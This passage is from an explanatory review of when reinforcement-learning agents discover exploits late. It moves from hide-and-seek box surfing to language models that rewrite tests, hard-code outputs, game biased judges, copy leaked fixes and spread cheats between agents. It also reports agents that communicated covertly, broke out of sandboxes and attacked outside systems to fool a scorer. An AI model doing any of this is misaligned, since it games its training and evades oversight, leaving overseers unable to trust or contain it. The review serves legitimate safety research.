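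PPO behaved similarly when the researchers trained it to control 512 different simulated robot bodies. With weak limits on how far the policy could move, performance leveled off even though the policy was still changing a lot. When they tightened the limit on an agent that had stopped improving and continued training, it immediately began to improve again and caught up with agents trained under the tighter limit from the start. Loosening the limit on a better agent made it worse.

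In Kinetix, a collection of two-dimensional physics tasks, performance under standard training leveled off before 10 billion steps. With over a million copies of the environment running in parallel, which provides more data per update, performance kept rising up to one trillion steps. One trillion steps is about 11 times as much experience as the hide-and-seek agents had before they began box surfing.

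Noisy updates probably explain some of the failures in OpenAI's small-batch runs. They could also have lengthened the main run's delay before box surfing appeared, though they don't explain that delay as easily, since surfing eventually appeared without any reported change of settings. Researchers could test this by copying the policy at, say, 200 million games, then continuing one copy with the original batch size and the other with a batch four times as large. If the large-batch copy started surfing after far fewer additional games, noise contributed to the delay.

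Agents can also improve without finding a new strategy. The Kinetix agents solved more tasks as training went on, but they may have done so by applying familiar skills more reliably. The result is strong evidence that performance can improve again after a plateau, but weaker evidence that agents will then find something as unexpected as box surfing.

### Late skills without learning opponents

Craftax is a useful test of whether late discoveries need opponents that learn, because its monsters fight back but do not learn. It is a single-player survival game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and armor, and descends through increasingly dangerous dungeon levels.

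Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) developed Craftax together with a simpler game, Craftax-Classic. In the simpler game, PPO reached about 90% of the best possible reward within a billion steps, which took less than an hour on one GPU. Little reward was left to gain, so training for much longer could not have revealed much. They designed the full version of Craftax to be harder.

*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes an agent that started from random play and trained with PPO for 20 billion steps. It reached 71% of the maximum reward, made armor, learned to cast fireballs and fought its way down to the sixth dungeon level, two levels above the final boss.

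To measure how hard this is, Cornelisse ran an untrained network through 1,000 games of up to 10,000 steps each. It entered the dungeon in about four of them. Of the game's 67 achievements, 53 never occurred. Cornelisse concludes that an agent can't discover these by accident without learning something else first.

That is a little too strong. An event that doesn't happen in 1,000 games could have a probability of up to about 0.3% per game, at the 95% confidence level. Twenty billion steps amount to two million games of 10,000 steps, so an achievement with a probability of one in 100,000 per game would turn up about 20 times by chance. But the conclusion must be right for the deeper levels, because a random player that rarely finds the entrance to the dungeon has practically no hope of surviving down to the sixth level.

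Late skills can therefore emerge without a learning opponent, as long as one skill makes the next one reachable. An agent that can make a pickaxe will come across stone far more often than one that can't, and the same update rule can then reinforce what it does with the stone. Similarly, seekers had to learn to move boxes and climb ramps before they had a realistic chance of surfing.

Craftax and hide-and-seek differ in who supplies the next problem. Craftax's designers attached a reward to each of 67 achievements, so the agent gets credit at many points. Once it has all of them, the agent has nothing more to learn from the game. In hide-and-seek, the opponents supplied the problems, and seekers earned nothing for the steps in between.

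Opponents can thus extend a curriculum beyond what the designers thought of, but not beyond what the game allows. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* gives this reason for expecting no seventh stage, calling the game's space of strategies inherently bounded. That must be true in some sense, since there are only so many useful things to do with nine boxes, two ramps and 240 time steps. But Go is bounded too, and its strongest programs still had a weakness that an amateur could exploit.

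The Go experiments suggest a better test than continuing the same run. Researchers could freeze the stage 6 hiders and train new seekers only to beat them, starting from several random seeds. If the new seekers found only better timing and the occasional unlocked box, the claim that no stage follows the sixth would be much more convincing. Another way into the fort would be a seventh stage that ordinary self-play had missed.

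## When do language models find exploits during reinforcement learning?

When researchers plant a loophole in a language model's training, the model often learns to exploit it within a few hundred training steps, and sometimes within a few dozen. A training step is one round of updates, typically based on a few hundred answers. The timing depends on how often the exploit already occurs by chance, how often correct solutions earn the same reward, and details such as the order of the problems.

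Unlike hide-and-seek, these language-model experiments usually have one learner and no opponent, and the loophole stays the same throughout the run. The learner is a pretrained model that can already write English and code, whereas the hide-and-seek agents began by moving at random. The runs are also far shorter. A run of 400 steps with 256 answers per step produces about 100,000 answers, while the hide-and-seek agents played 380 million games before box surfing appeared.

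Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that needs no value function. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 16, and the training software compares each answer's reward $r$ with the rest of the group:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Suppose a coding answer gets 0.5 points if it runs and 3 more if it passes the tests. On a hard problem, all 16 answers run but only one passes, by cheating. Its advantage is about 3.9. If eight other answers had passed honestly, the cheat and the eight correct solutions would each have had an advantage of only 0.9. If all 16 had passed, every advantage would be zero. Training therefore reinforces a cheat most strongly on problems the model can't otherwise solve.

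### 325 runs with two loopholes

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs of the 0.6-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model. The runs covered 33 training recipes, which differed in settings such as the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. In total, the runs produced 19.3 million answers, about one-twentieth of the number of hide-and-seek games played before box surfing appeared.

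All the problems came from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. In 305 of the runs, the prompt named a function, run_tests(), that would evaluate the model's solution, but didn't show that function. If the model wrote its own run_tests(), the training software ran that version, so a wrong solution with a test that always passed got full reward.

In the other 20 runs, the prompt asked for minimalist code that passes the examples shown, and passing them was enough for full reward, so the model could hard-code the expected outputs. One answer to a problem about coloring a grid returned the right number for three grid sizes and 0 for all others.

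Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers contain a hack. For the run_tests() loophole, they also count failed attempts and correct solutions that come with a rigged test as hacks. Their measure therefore shows how common the behavior is, which can differ from how much reward it brings.

Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. Some took substantially longer than models with a lower initial rate. The same starting model also reached onset at very different times under different training recipes, and onset time varied between repeated runs of a single recipe.

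The hard-coding loophole suggests one reason why initial rates can mislead. Early on, many answers were flawed programs that passed only the examples, while explicit hard-coding was much rarer. Hard-coding still took over, perhaps because it works on almost any problem, whereas a flawed program passes the examples by luck.

Sampling more answers per problem made hacking start earlier. If a hack occurs in one answer in 1,000, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing one, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. But Deng and colleagues measure onset in training steps, and a step with 64 answers per problem produces four times as many answers as a step with 16. If the run with 64 reaches onset in half as many steps, it has still produced twice as many answers by then.

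### Predicting the onset

Deng and colleagues then built a simulator to predict onset without the full training run. For each problem, it tracks only the probabilities that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else, instead of the model's billions of parameters. At every simulated step, it draws random answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities according to the answers drawn.

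The update works on log-odds. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds of hacking on a given problem, relative to the "something else" category. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, the rule is

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = (1 + \eta\, m)\,\Delta + \eta\, b$$

Here $\eta$ follows the learning rate, $m$ strengthens or weakens the existing shift, and $b$ adds a new shift. The simulator calculates $m$ and $b$ from the whole batch, weighting each answer by its advantage, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. It estimates the strength of these links between problems from real reference runs. A matching rule applies to correct answers.

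Under this rule, steady shifts in log-odds can change behavior suddenly. Suppose 0.1% of answers to a problem are hacks and almost none are correct. Raising the log-odds of a hack by 2 increases the share of hacks to 0.7%, and three more shifts of the same size increase it to 5%, 29% and then 75%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the last two shifts.

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model, all with one recipe, and used it to predict the large model's median onset under eight recipes. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the large model under the same recipe. The simulator can be more accurate than real runs because the median of five runs is noisy, while the simulator can average over 100 simulated runs.

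The 11.3% average slightly understates the simulator's error because it includes the recipe with the lowest learning rate, for which both methods had an error of exactly zero. Those runs presumably didn't reach onset, and in such cases Deng and colleagues record the last step of training as the onset, which makes the prediction easy. Without that recipe, the simulator still has the lower average error, at 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the real runs.

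It also used little computing time. The ten reference runs took about 133 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, and one run of the large model took about 49.

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four promising orderings of the same problems, then tested them in real training. On average, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later than with four ordinary orderings. The model's rate of correct answers before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. The ordinary orderings included one that put the most hack-prone problems first and another that put the easiest first, which led to hacking earlier than many alternatives. The delay relative to a random order may therefore be smaller than 96.6%.

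The result for the easy-first order is a concern because training often starts with easy problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hardest problems until late in the run, when there are few correct solutions to compete with the hacks.

### Competition from correct solutions

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested this idea more directly. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems and allowed them to rewrite the tests. Training went through three phases, which appeared with all five seeds for both models:

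1. For about the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but seldom gained from it. Their new tests still checked for particular results, and their own solutions failed those checks.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting tests, but now replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail. This soon became the dominant behavior.

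Someone who looked only at step 20 could have concluded that training had cured the models of cheating.

When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to cheating. Llama solved fewer of them and did return to cheating. Wu and Tang then changed the incentive while keeping the problems the same, by limiting how many correct answers could count toward each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking rose sharply.

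Wu and Tang think the models learned something during the second phase about what a passing answer looks like, which helped them cheat better. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) similarly proposes that, before any hacking is visible, training teaches a model to judge whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the grader will accept it. A simpler explanation for Wu and Tang's result is that a few answers may have used print statements by chance, and training reinforced those answers because they worked.

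Easy tasks don't always protect against hacking. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a model with about one billion parameters wrote short texts to a list of requirements, such as using no commas. The company secretly added a reward for using the word "silver." Half of the model's texts contained "silver" after 38 steps when it had to meet every requirement to get the ordinary reward, which it almost never did. Reaching that share took 47 steps when the ordinary reward depended only on the easiest requirement, which the model always met, and 77 steps when it got credit for each of seven requirements.

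The company's explanation is that hacking spreads fastest when the model has nothing else to improve. This fits the formula for the advantage, because if all the answers in a group earn the same ordinary reward, only the secret bonus distinguishes them. But the company reports only one figure for each condition, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

In the "silver" experiment, including the secret word earned a bonus on top of the ordinary reward, so even a perfect text would have scored higher with the word in it. Rewriting LeetCode tests earned no more than a correct solution did, so a model that solves most of its coding problems has little to gain from cheating.

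### Doubling the training made no difference

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on a hard and an easy set of problems, both with the run_tests() loophole. Most of the paper is about automated monitors that penalize hacking, which models often learn to evade, but they also ran training without monitors. The model initially solved 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy set, and they trained it ten times on each.

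All ten runs on the hard set ended up hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. If difficulty made no difference, all four runs without hacking would fall in the easy set about 4% of the time. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on average with the easy set. The paper counts a run as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers, so its onset times aren't directly comparable with those of Deng and colleagues.

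Wong and colleagues continued all ten easy runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether the four remaining runs were just slow. The rates of hacking and of correct solutions on test problems barely changed, either on average or in individual runs, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that training had converged.

This is good evidence that not every run with an available loophole is moving steadily toward exploiting it. A likely reason is that correct solutions had become common enough that hacks offered little advantage. The researchers also penalized the model for moving too far from its starting behavior, which would tend to limit how much it changed.

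Still, judging by hide-and-seek, doubling the training is a weak test. The seekers learned nothing new as their training doubled from 110 million to 220 million games, and box surfing took hold after another 160 million. Because of the cost, Wong and colleagues didn't extend the runs on the other problem sets.

### When the grader is a biased judge

Many tasks, such as giving health advice, can't be scored by running tests, so developers often have a second language model score the answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a bias in such a scoring model to study how soon the model being trained finds it.

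They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions. The reward was a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. They tried four features, one at a time: particular words, warm closing phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. Because they recorded the ordinary score separately, they could see when the reward diverged from the quality of the answers.

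They define onset as the step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature both meet their thresholds. Since any threshold is arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations, with a bonus of 0.08 to 0.12 and a share of 15% to 30%. They took the most common step as the onset and also reported the full range.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 definitions | Odds ratio |
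|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Warm closing phrases | No hacking | – | – |
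| Health | Three-part format | No hacking | – | – |

The latest onset came after about seven times as many steps as the earliest, even though the model and bonus size were the same. For the three-part format, changing only the definition of onset can shift the measured onset by 142 steps.

Wang and colleagues think the onset of hacking depends on whether the feature tends to occur in good answers. The odds ratio in the table measures this over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. Training that favors good answers would discourage self-praise at first, despite the bonus, but would have little such effect on a feature with a ratio near 1. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on six runs.

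How quickly a hack spreads after onset seems to depend instead on how hard it is for the model to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3 directly for each feature, it produced the three-part format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. In training, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. The other features spread much faster. Box surfing may have been slow both because it was hard to perform and because the seekers lost time on its early steps.

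### Reports from real training

Developers have found many exploits that nobody planted. Many occur in software tasks built from real bug fixes, because the fix can still be in the files that the model receives. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that used Git, which stores the history of a project's code, to look up the official fix and copy it. In other tasks, the model found a spare copy of the code it was supposed to write. The agents in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) also searched the Git history, or downloaded the original source code from the internet. Both teams responded by removing the leaked solutions or blocking access to them.

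Models sometimes try another exploit when one is blocked. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), when the Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports opposite exploits under two versions of a reward for correct reasoning steps. Under one, models split simple operations into many tiny steps to raise the share that was correct. Under the other, they put the whole solution into a single step, which earned a perfect score if that step was correct.

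In real training, then, the set of loopholes changes because developers close them while the model learns, a little like hiders locking the ramps. Developers can also look for loopholes before the model finds them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on the MiMo model, describes a deliberate search that found many loopholes the developers had not seen the model use during training and that their usual cleanup would have missed.

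Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company undid three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a saved version from before this behavior and changed the training tasks.

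Anthropic also writes that it did not detect the tendency of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to hack until late in training. The hacking could have been common for some time before anyone looked for it, so late detection doesn't show that it began late. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

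None of these reports gives an onset with a threshold and a step number, as the experiments do. They show that models find unplanned exploits in ordinary training, but they give little evidence about whether this usually happens early or late.

Anthropic ran one experiment on what happens if nobody intervenes. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 of the company's real environments that they knew to be hackable. The model learned to hack them. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organizations' systems to steal an answer key, which the version before this training never did. It seemed well behaved when there was no clear grader to satisfy.

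This suggests that extensive hacking can change what a model works toward, as well as which exploits it can use. Højmark and colleagues found something similar with a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack. In a test of coding style, beliefs about the grader's preferences shifted the original model's choices by 33 percentage points and the hacking-trained version's by 86. A second model with the same kind of training changed far less.

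### How close is this to box surfing?

The clearest resemblance is a long period of little change followed by rapid growth. In another Prime Intellect experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the company secretly rewarded one word in each run. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 stories per step.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
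|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

For the more common words, the wait grew more slowly than in the toy model of rare behavior, where it is proportional to rarity. "Midnight" was five times rarer than "forgotten" but took less than twice as long. Comparing answers within a group probably helps, because a lone success gets a large advantage. The wait was much longer for the rarest words. For a word in 0.16% of stories, about four batches in five would contain no example, so most early updates had nothing to reinforce.

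The smallest shares are rough because they correspond to only one, two and three appearances in 640 stories. "Tuesday" may have been as common as "copper," or many times rarer.

Prime Intellect's data support the claim that a behavior seen as rarely as once in several hundred answers can take over, but not its broader conclusion that there is "no safe rarity threshold" for reward hacks. A word that occurred in only one story in a million would have about a 99% chance of never appearing in a whole run of 12,800 stories, and training would then have had nothing to amplify. Accidental box surfing might have been that rare.

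Most of the experiments deliberately used exploits that were easy to find. Rewriting a test takes a few lines of code that a pretrained model already knows how to write, and Wu and Tang's models tried it from the first step. In the run_tests() experiments, the prompt named the function to replace. Some researchers have given models more help. Wong and colleagues point out that earlier work, including *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), relied on prompting, fine-tuning or length penalties to get models to hack.

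Fine-tuning can affect how often models use exploits. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), three Qwen models hacked a standard coding test more often after fine-tuning on example solutions to a number puzzle, and more often again after reinforcement learning on that puzzle. On the puzzle, the models had overridden the program that checked their answers, but on the coding test they hard-coded the visible test cases.

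Models have hacked much less when exploits were harder to find. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit. Some were trivial, and others were hard even for the best open models of the time. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations of the method. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacking was just buggy code that passed incomplete tests.

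But a smaller Qwen3 model learned to overwrite run_tests() in every one of Wong and colleagues' runs on hard problems. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't easily generalize cheating from one problem to another. That limitation would matter much more with 26 kinds of exploit than with a single exploit that works on every problem. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 used the other 13 less than 5% of the time without being told to cheat, compared with about 25% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. When the prompt did ask for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Qwen3 could find many of these exploits but rarely tried to unless prompted, so training had few successful examples to reinforce.

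## What happens when many language-model agents train or work together?

Groups of language-model agents find exploits, but usually not the way the hide-and-seek seekers did. In much of the evidence from 2026, the agents' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never changed. One agent found an exploit within hours or a few games, and others often copied it. The closest match to a late exploit comes from self-play in mathematics, where a model that wrote practice problems learned to write useless ones over a long training run.

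### Teams that can already talk

A team of language-model agents often consists of copies of one pretrained model, each with its own context (the text it has read and written so far). The hide-and-seek agents also shared a network, and teammates shared a reward, but they could not send messages and they faced opponents that were learning to beat them. Language-model agents can read instructions and question one another before any further training, and in many setups they only cooperate.

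In *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs*, Burtenshaw and Rasul (2026) of the AI platform Hugging Face give a small example, training a team for roughly $50 of computing time. Each of four copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model receives only its own number, from 1 to 99, and its teammates' names. The team has to collect all the numbers by message and sort them. According to 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report, 75 updates raised the team's success rate from 6.56% to 82.34%.

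Learning was probably this quick because the untrained team already succeeded about once in 15 attempts. At that rate, about two-thirds of 16-attempt sets would contain at least one success, so training had successes to reinforce from the start.

Practice in such games can also help models with other tasks, whereas hide-and-seek training helped only slightly. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on three games in which players talk, work with teammates and guess hidden roles. Against a much stronger model, the 4-billion-parameter version's win rate rose from 33% to 81% on those games and from 39% to 54% on three others. The training combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples, so these gains don't show how much the model learned from playing.

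### Self-play with a problem writer

*SPIRAL* (2025) applies the familiar form of self-play, zero-sum games, to language models. Other methods give copies of a model different jobs instead of having them compete. One copy, the Conjecturer, writes problems, and another, the Solver, tries to solve them. The Conjecturer earns reward for problems that are hard but not impossible, so in principle the problems get harder as the Solver improves.

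In practice, these runs tend to stall. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied why by training a 7-billion-parameter model for much longer than earlier projects had. They used 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. In each round, the Solver tried every theorem eight times, and the Conjecturer wrote a simpler, related problem for each unsolved theorem. Over 200 rounds, the model produced about 6.3 million answers. That is roughly 100 times as many as in an average run in Deng and colleagues' study of planted loopholes, but only a sixtieth of the number of hide-and-seek games played before box surfing appeared.

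If the Solver succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts at a problem, the Conjecturer's reward is

$$\text{reward} = (1-s) \times q$$

Here $q$ is a quality score from a third copy of the model, the Guide. The reward is zero if the Solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. Without $q$, the highest reward is 0.875, for a problem that the Solver proves exactly once in eight attempts. Such a problem might be a useful stepping stone toward a hard theorem, but it might also just be convoluted.

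When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the Conjecturer learned to write convoluted statements. Their conclusions became very long, and over 80% of them were alternatives joined by "or." These statements did not help the Solver prove the original theorems. The Conjecturer was hacking a flawed reward rather than exploiting the environment, since Lean still checked the proofs correctly.

Bailey and colleagues write that they saw this decline only because their runs were longer than earlier ones. This is good evidence that more training can expose a problem that doesn't appear in shorter runs. But unlike the seekers, the Conjecturer didn't have to discover a difficult sequence of moves. Some of the original theorems had "or" in their conclusions, so the model probably wrote such statements occasionally from the start, and training made them more common. *When Updating Stops Being Learning*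 (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning with checkable answers works mainly in this way, by sharpening reasoning that the original model could already produce.

With the Guide in place, the quality score stayed high throughout training. This doesn't mean the reward had only one weakness, because the researchers had removed the exploits they could see before the main run began, as with the early versions of hide-and-seek. They did a long test run, read the problems it produced, and then wrote instructions telling the Guide to mark down the flaws they had noticed.

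The Solver kept proving more theorems, though it is harder to say whether it found new strategies. Bailey and colleagues describe the share of theorems solved after $C$ answers with the curve

$$P(C) = P_0 + \frac{A - P_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The fitted curve starts at $P_0$, rises once at a speed set by $B$, passes its midpoint at $C_{\text{mid}}$ and levels off at a ceiling $A$. The fit puts their method's ceiling 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, and it barely changes when they leave out the last 30% of the data. But a curve of this shape can't include a second rise. A similar curve fitted to the number of hide-and-seek strategies seen in the first 200 million games would have put the ceiling at about four.

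Researchers disagree about how to keep self-play stable. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) argues that the choice of which problems enter training matters more than the design of the reward. In one experiment, the solver earned reward for agreeing with its own other answers. Giving the problem writer access to correct answers made training collapse sooner, because clean problems led the solver most quickly to consistent but wrong answers. This doesn't contradict the result with the Guide, because Lean graded Bailey and colleagues' Solver reliably, which left the Conjecturer's reward as the obvious weak point.

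### Finding exploits without training

A model can also discover an exploit while its weights stay fixed. The knowledge is then only in its context, so a new copy of the model starts without it.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied this with Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a collection of text games with planted loopholes. Each game has a simulated file system. In the word-guessing game Wordle, for example, a hidden file contains the answer, and the software records whether the model opens it.

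GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 sequences of ten Wordle games, with a memory of the earlier games in the sequence. They often played several games before they first cheated by opening the file, and after that they almost always cheated again. Two other models never cheated in this setup.

There are simpler explanations for the hacking that Roth and colleagues call "addictive." A model with a constant 20% chance of coming across the file in each game will take five games on average to find it, even if it learns nothing from the earlier ones. Once it knows where the answer is, looking it up again is easier than solving the puzzle.

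The two-player games had different loopholes. A model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent would read. Five models played against copies of themselves in three of these games, but neither side's weights changed, so there was no arms race. Telling a model that its opponent was very weak or cutting-edge made little difference to how often it cheated. The model and the game mattered more.

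In a broader test, 12 models read the opponent's instructions in an average of 17.5% of three-game sequences and tampered with its input in an average of 3.8%. GLM-5.1 read the instructions in 60% of its sequences, while five models never did. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro tampered often, in 31.4% of its sequences.

Exploits can also spread between agents with fixed weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test. The agents could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. When the team's shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

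In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw its six neighbors' latest code. One planted agent cheated in every round. Another 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When these honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they warned the others about the faulty test, the share was 12% after three rounds.

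The rising share of cheats depended largely on what agents had already seen in the conversation, though someone who saw only the rise could easily attribute it to training. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared.

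### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' behavior during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unplanned channel. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

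Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in the channel. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. In the coding experiments with planted loopholes, cheating also usually spread more easily when correct solutions were scarce.

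More than 50 agents were using the channel within a few hours of the first message. In a separate summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. The evaluation is evidence of what capable models can find with enough attempts and time, not of a strategy that emerged late in training.

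Communication also removes much of the slow start that probably delayed box surfing. A lucky seeker could pass on its trick only through a small change to the shared policy, but when a language-model agent describes a trick it has found, every agent that reads the message can try it immediately. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a rare discovery had a good chance of happening at least once.

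### What OpenAI has disclosed about training

OpenAI describes similar behavior during training, which Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover. In May 2026, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in shared storage, at first because their tasks required files they couldn't reach. OpenAI later reviewed the written reasoning from one of the runs that produced the main model in the July incident. It found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more common over part of one run.

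Some of this probing earned reward, so training reinforced it. OpenAI believes the communication began as a side effect of training with an official collaboration tool, which taught the models that working with other agents is useful. The main model had also trained while the unplanned channel was available, so practice may partly explain its quick start in July.

These trends are closer to hide-and-seek because the weights were changing, but they don't yet establish late discovery. A hide-and-seek arena resets every game, while notes in shared storage can remain for later agents to read. More serious communication could therefore result from changes in the model, a larger store of notes, or both. In Vaid's networks, contact with other agents' work was enough to increase cheating without any training.

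OpenAI could tell these explanations apart by putting an early and a late version of the model in identical environments with no old notes. If the late version set up a channel far more often, training would be the likely cause.

### Could agents shape one another's training?

If agents can affect whether their teammates succeed, they might also affect what training reinforces. An agent could help teammates that behave as it prefers and hinder the others. The favored behavior would then succeed more often, so training would make it more common. Khoriaty and Riché (2026) call this social sanction gaming in *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement*, and describe their argument as conceptual and speculative.

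Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of attempts with a teammate's help and 30% without it. The teammate helps only when the agent writes terse comments, which it does in 10% of attempts. If success earns a reward of 1, the agent averages 0.34. Attempts with terse comments have an average advantage of +0.36, and the others have an average advantage of −0.04. The average training signal is the same as if the designers had added a bonus of 0.4 for terse comments.

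If the two agents share a team reward, selective help reduces their average from 0.70 to 0.34, so training should discourage it. If each agent gets a separate reward, the helper may lose nothing, and training would do little to remove the habit. Khoriaty and Riché likewise expect the pressure against selective help to depend on how rewards work.

In the July incident, Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents. Both findings show some of the behavior agents would need to influence training by choosing whom to help, but neither shows agents doing so.

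Researchers could test the mechanism with a harmless trait. They could instruct one agent in each team to help only teammates that use a particular word, train those teammates and then test them alone. In a control group, the agent would help just as often but at random. If the word became more common only in the first group, selective help would have shaped the training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This method could help separate the effect of teammates' help from other causes.

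A harder test would check whether agents do this without instructions. Researchers could test whether helpers favor teammates with traits irrelevant to the task, and whether this bias is stronger when the helpers believe the results will be used in training. If the bias is equally strong when they don't believe this, it might only mean that agents find some teammates' messages easier to understand.

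## Does the case show that longer training will reach hidden loopholes?

Hide-and-seek supports a modest conclusion about longer training. The argument has four premises:

1. After about 110 million games, the agents' behavior looked settled, and the researchers believed they had seen the last stage.
2. Training continued with the same rules, reward and learning method.
3. After about 380 million games, seekers were using an exploit that the researchers had not foreseen.
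4. Nothing the researchers reported measuring in between distinguished this run from one in which learning had really ended.

So settled behavior, on its own, is weak evidence that further training will find no loophole.

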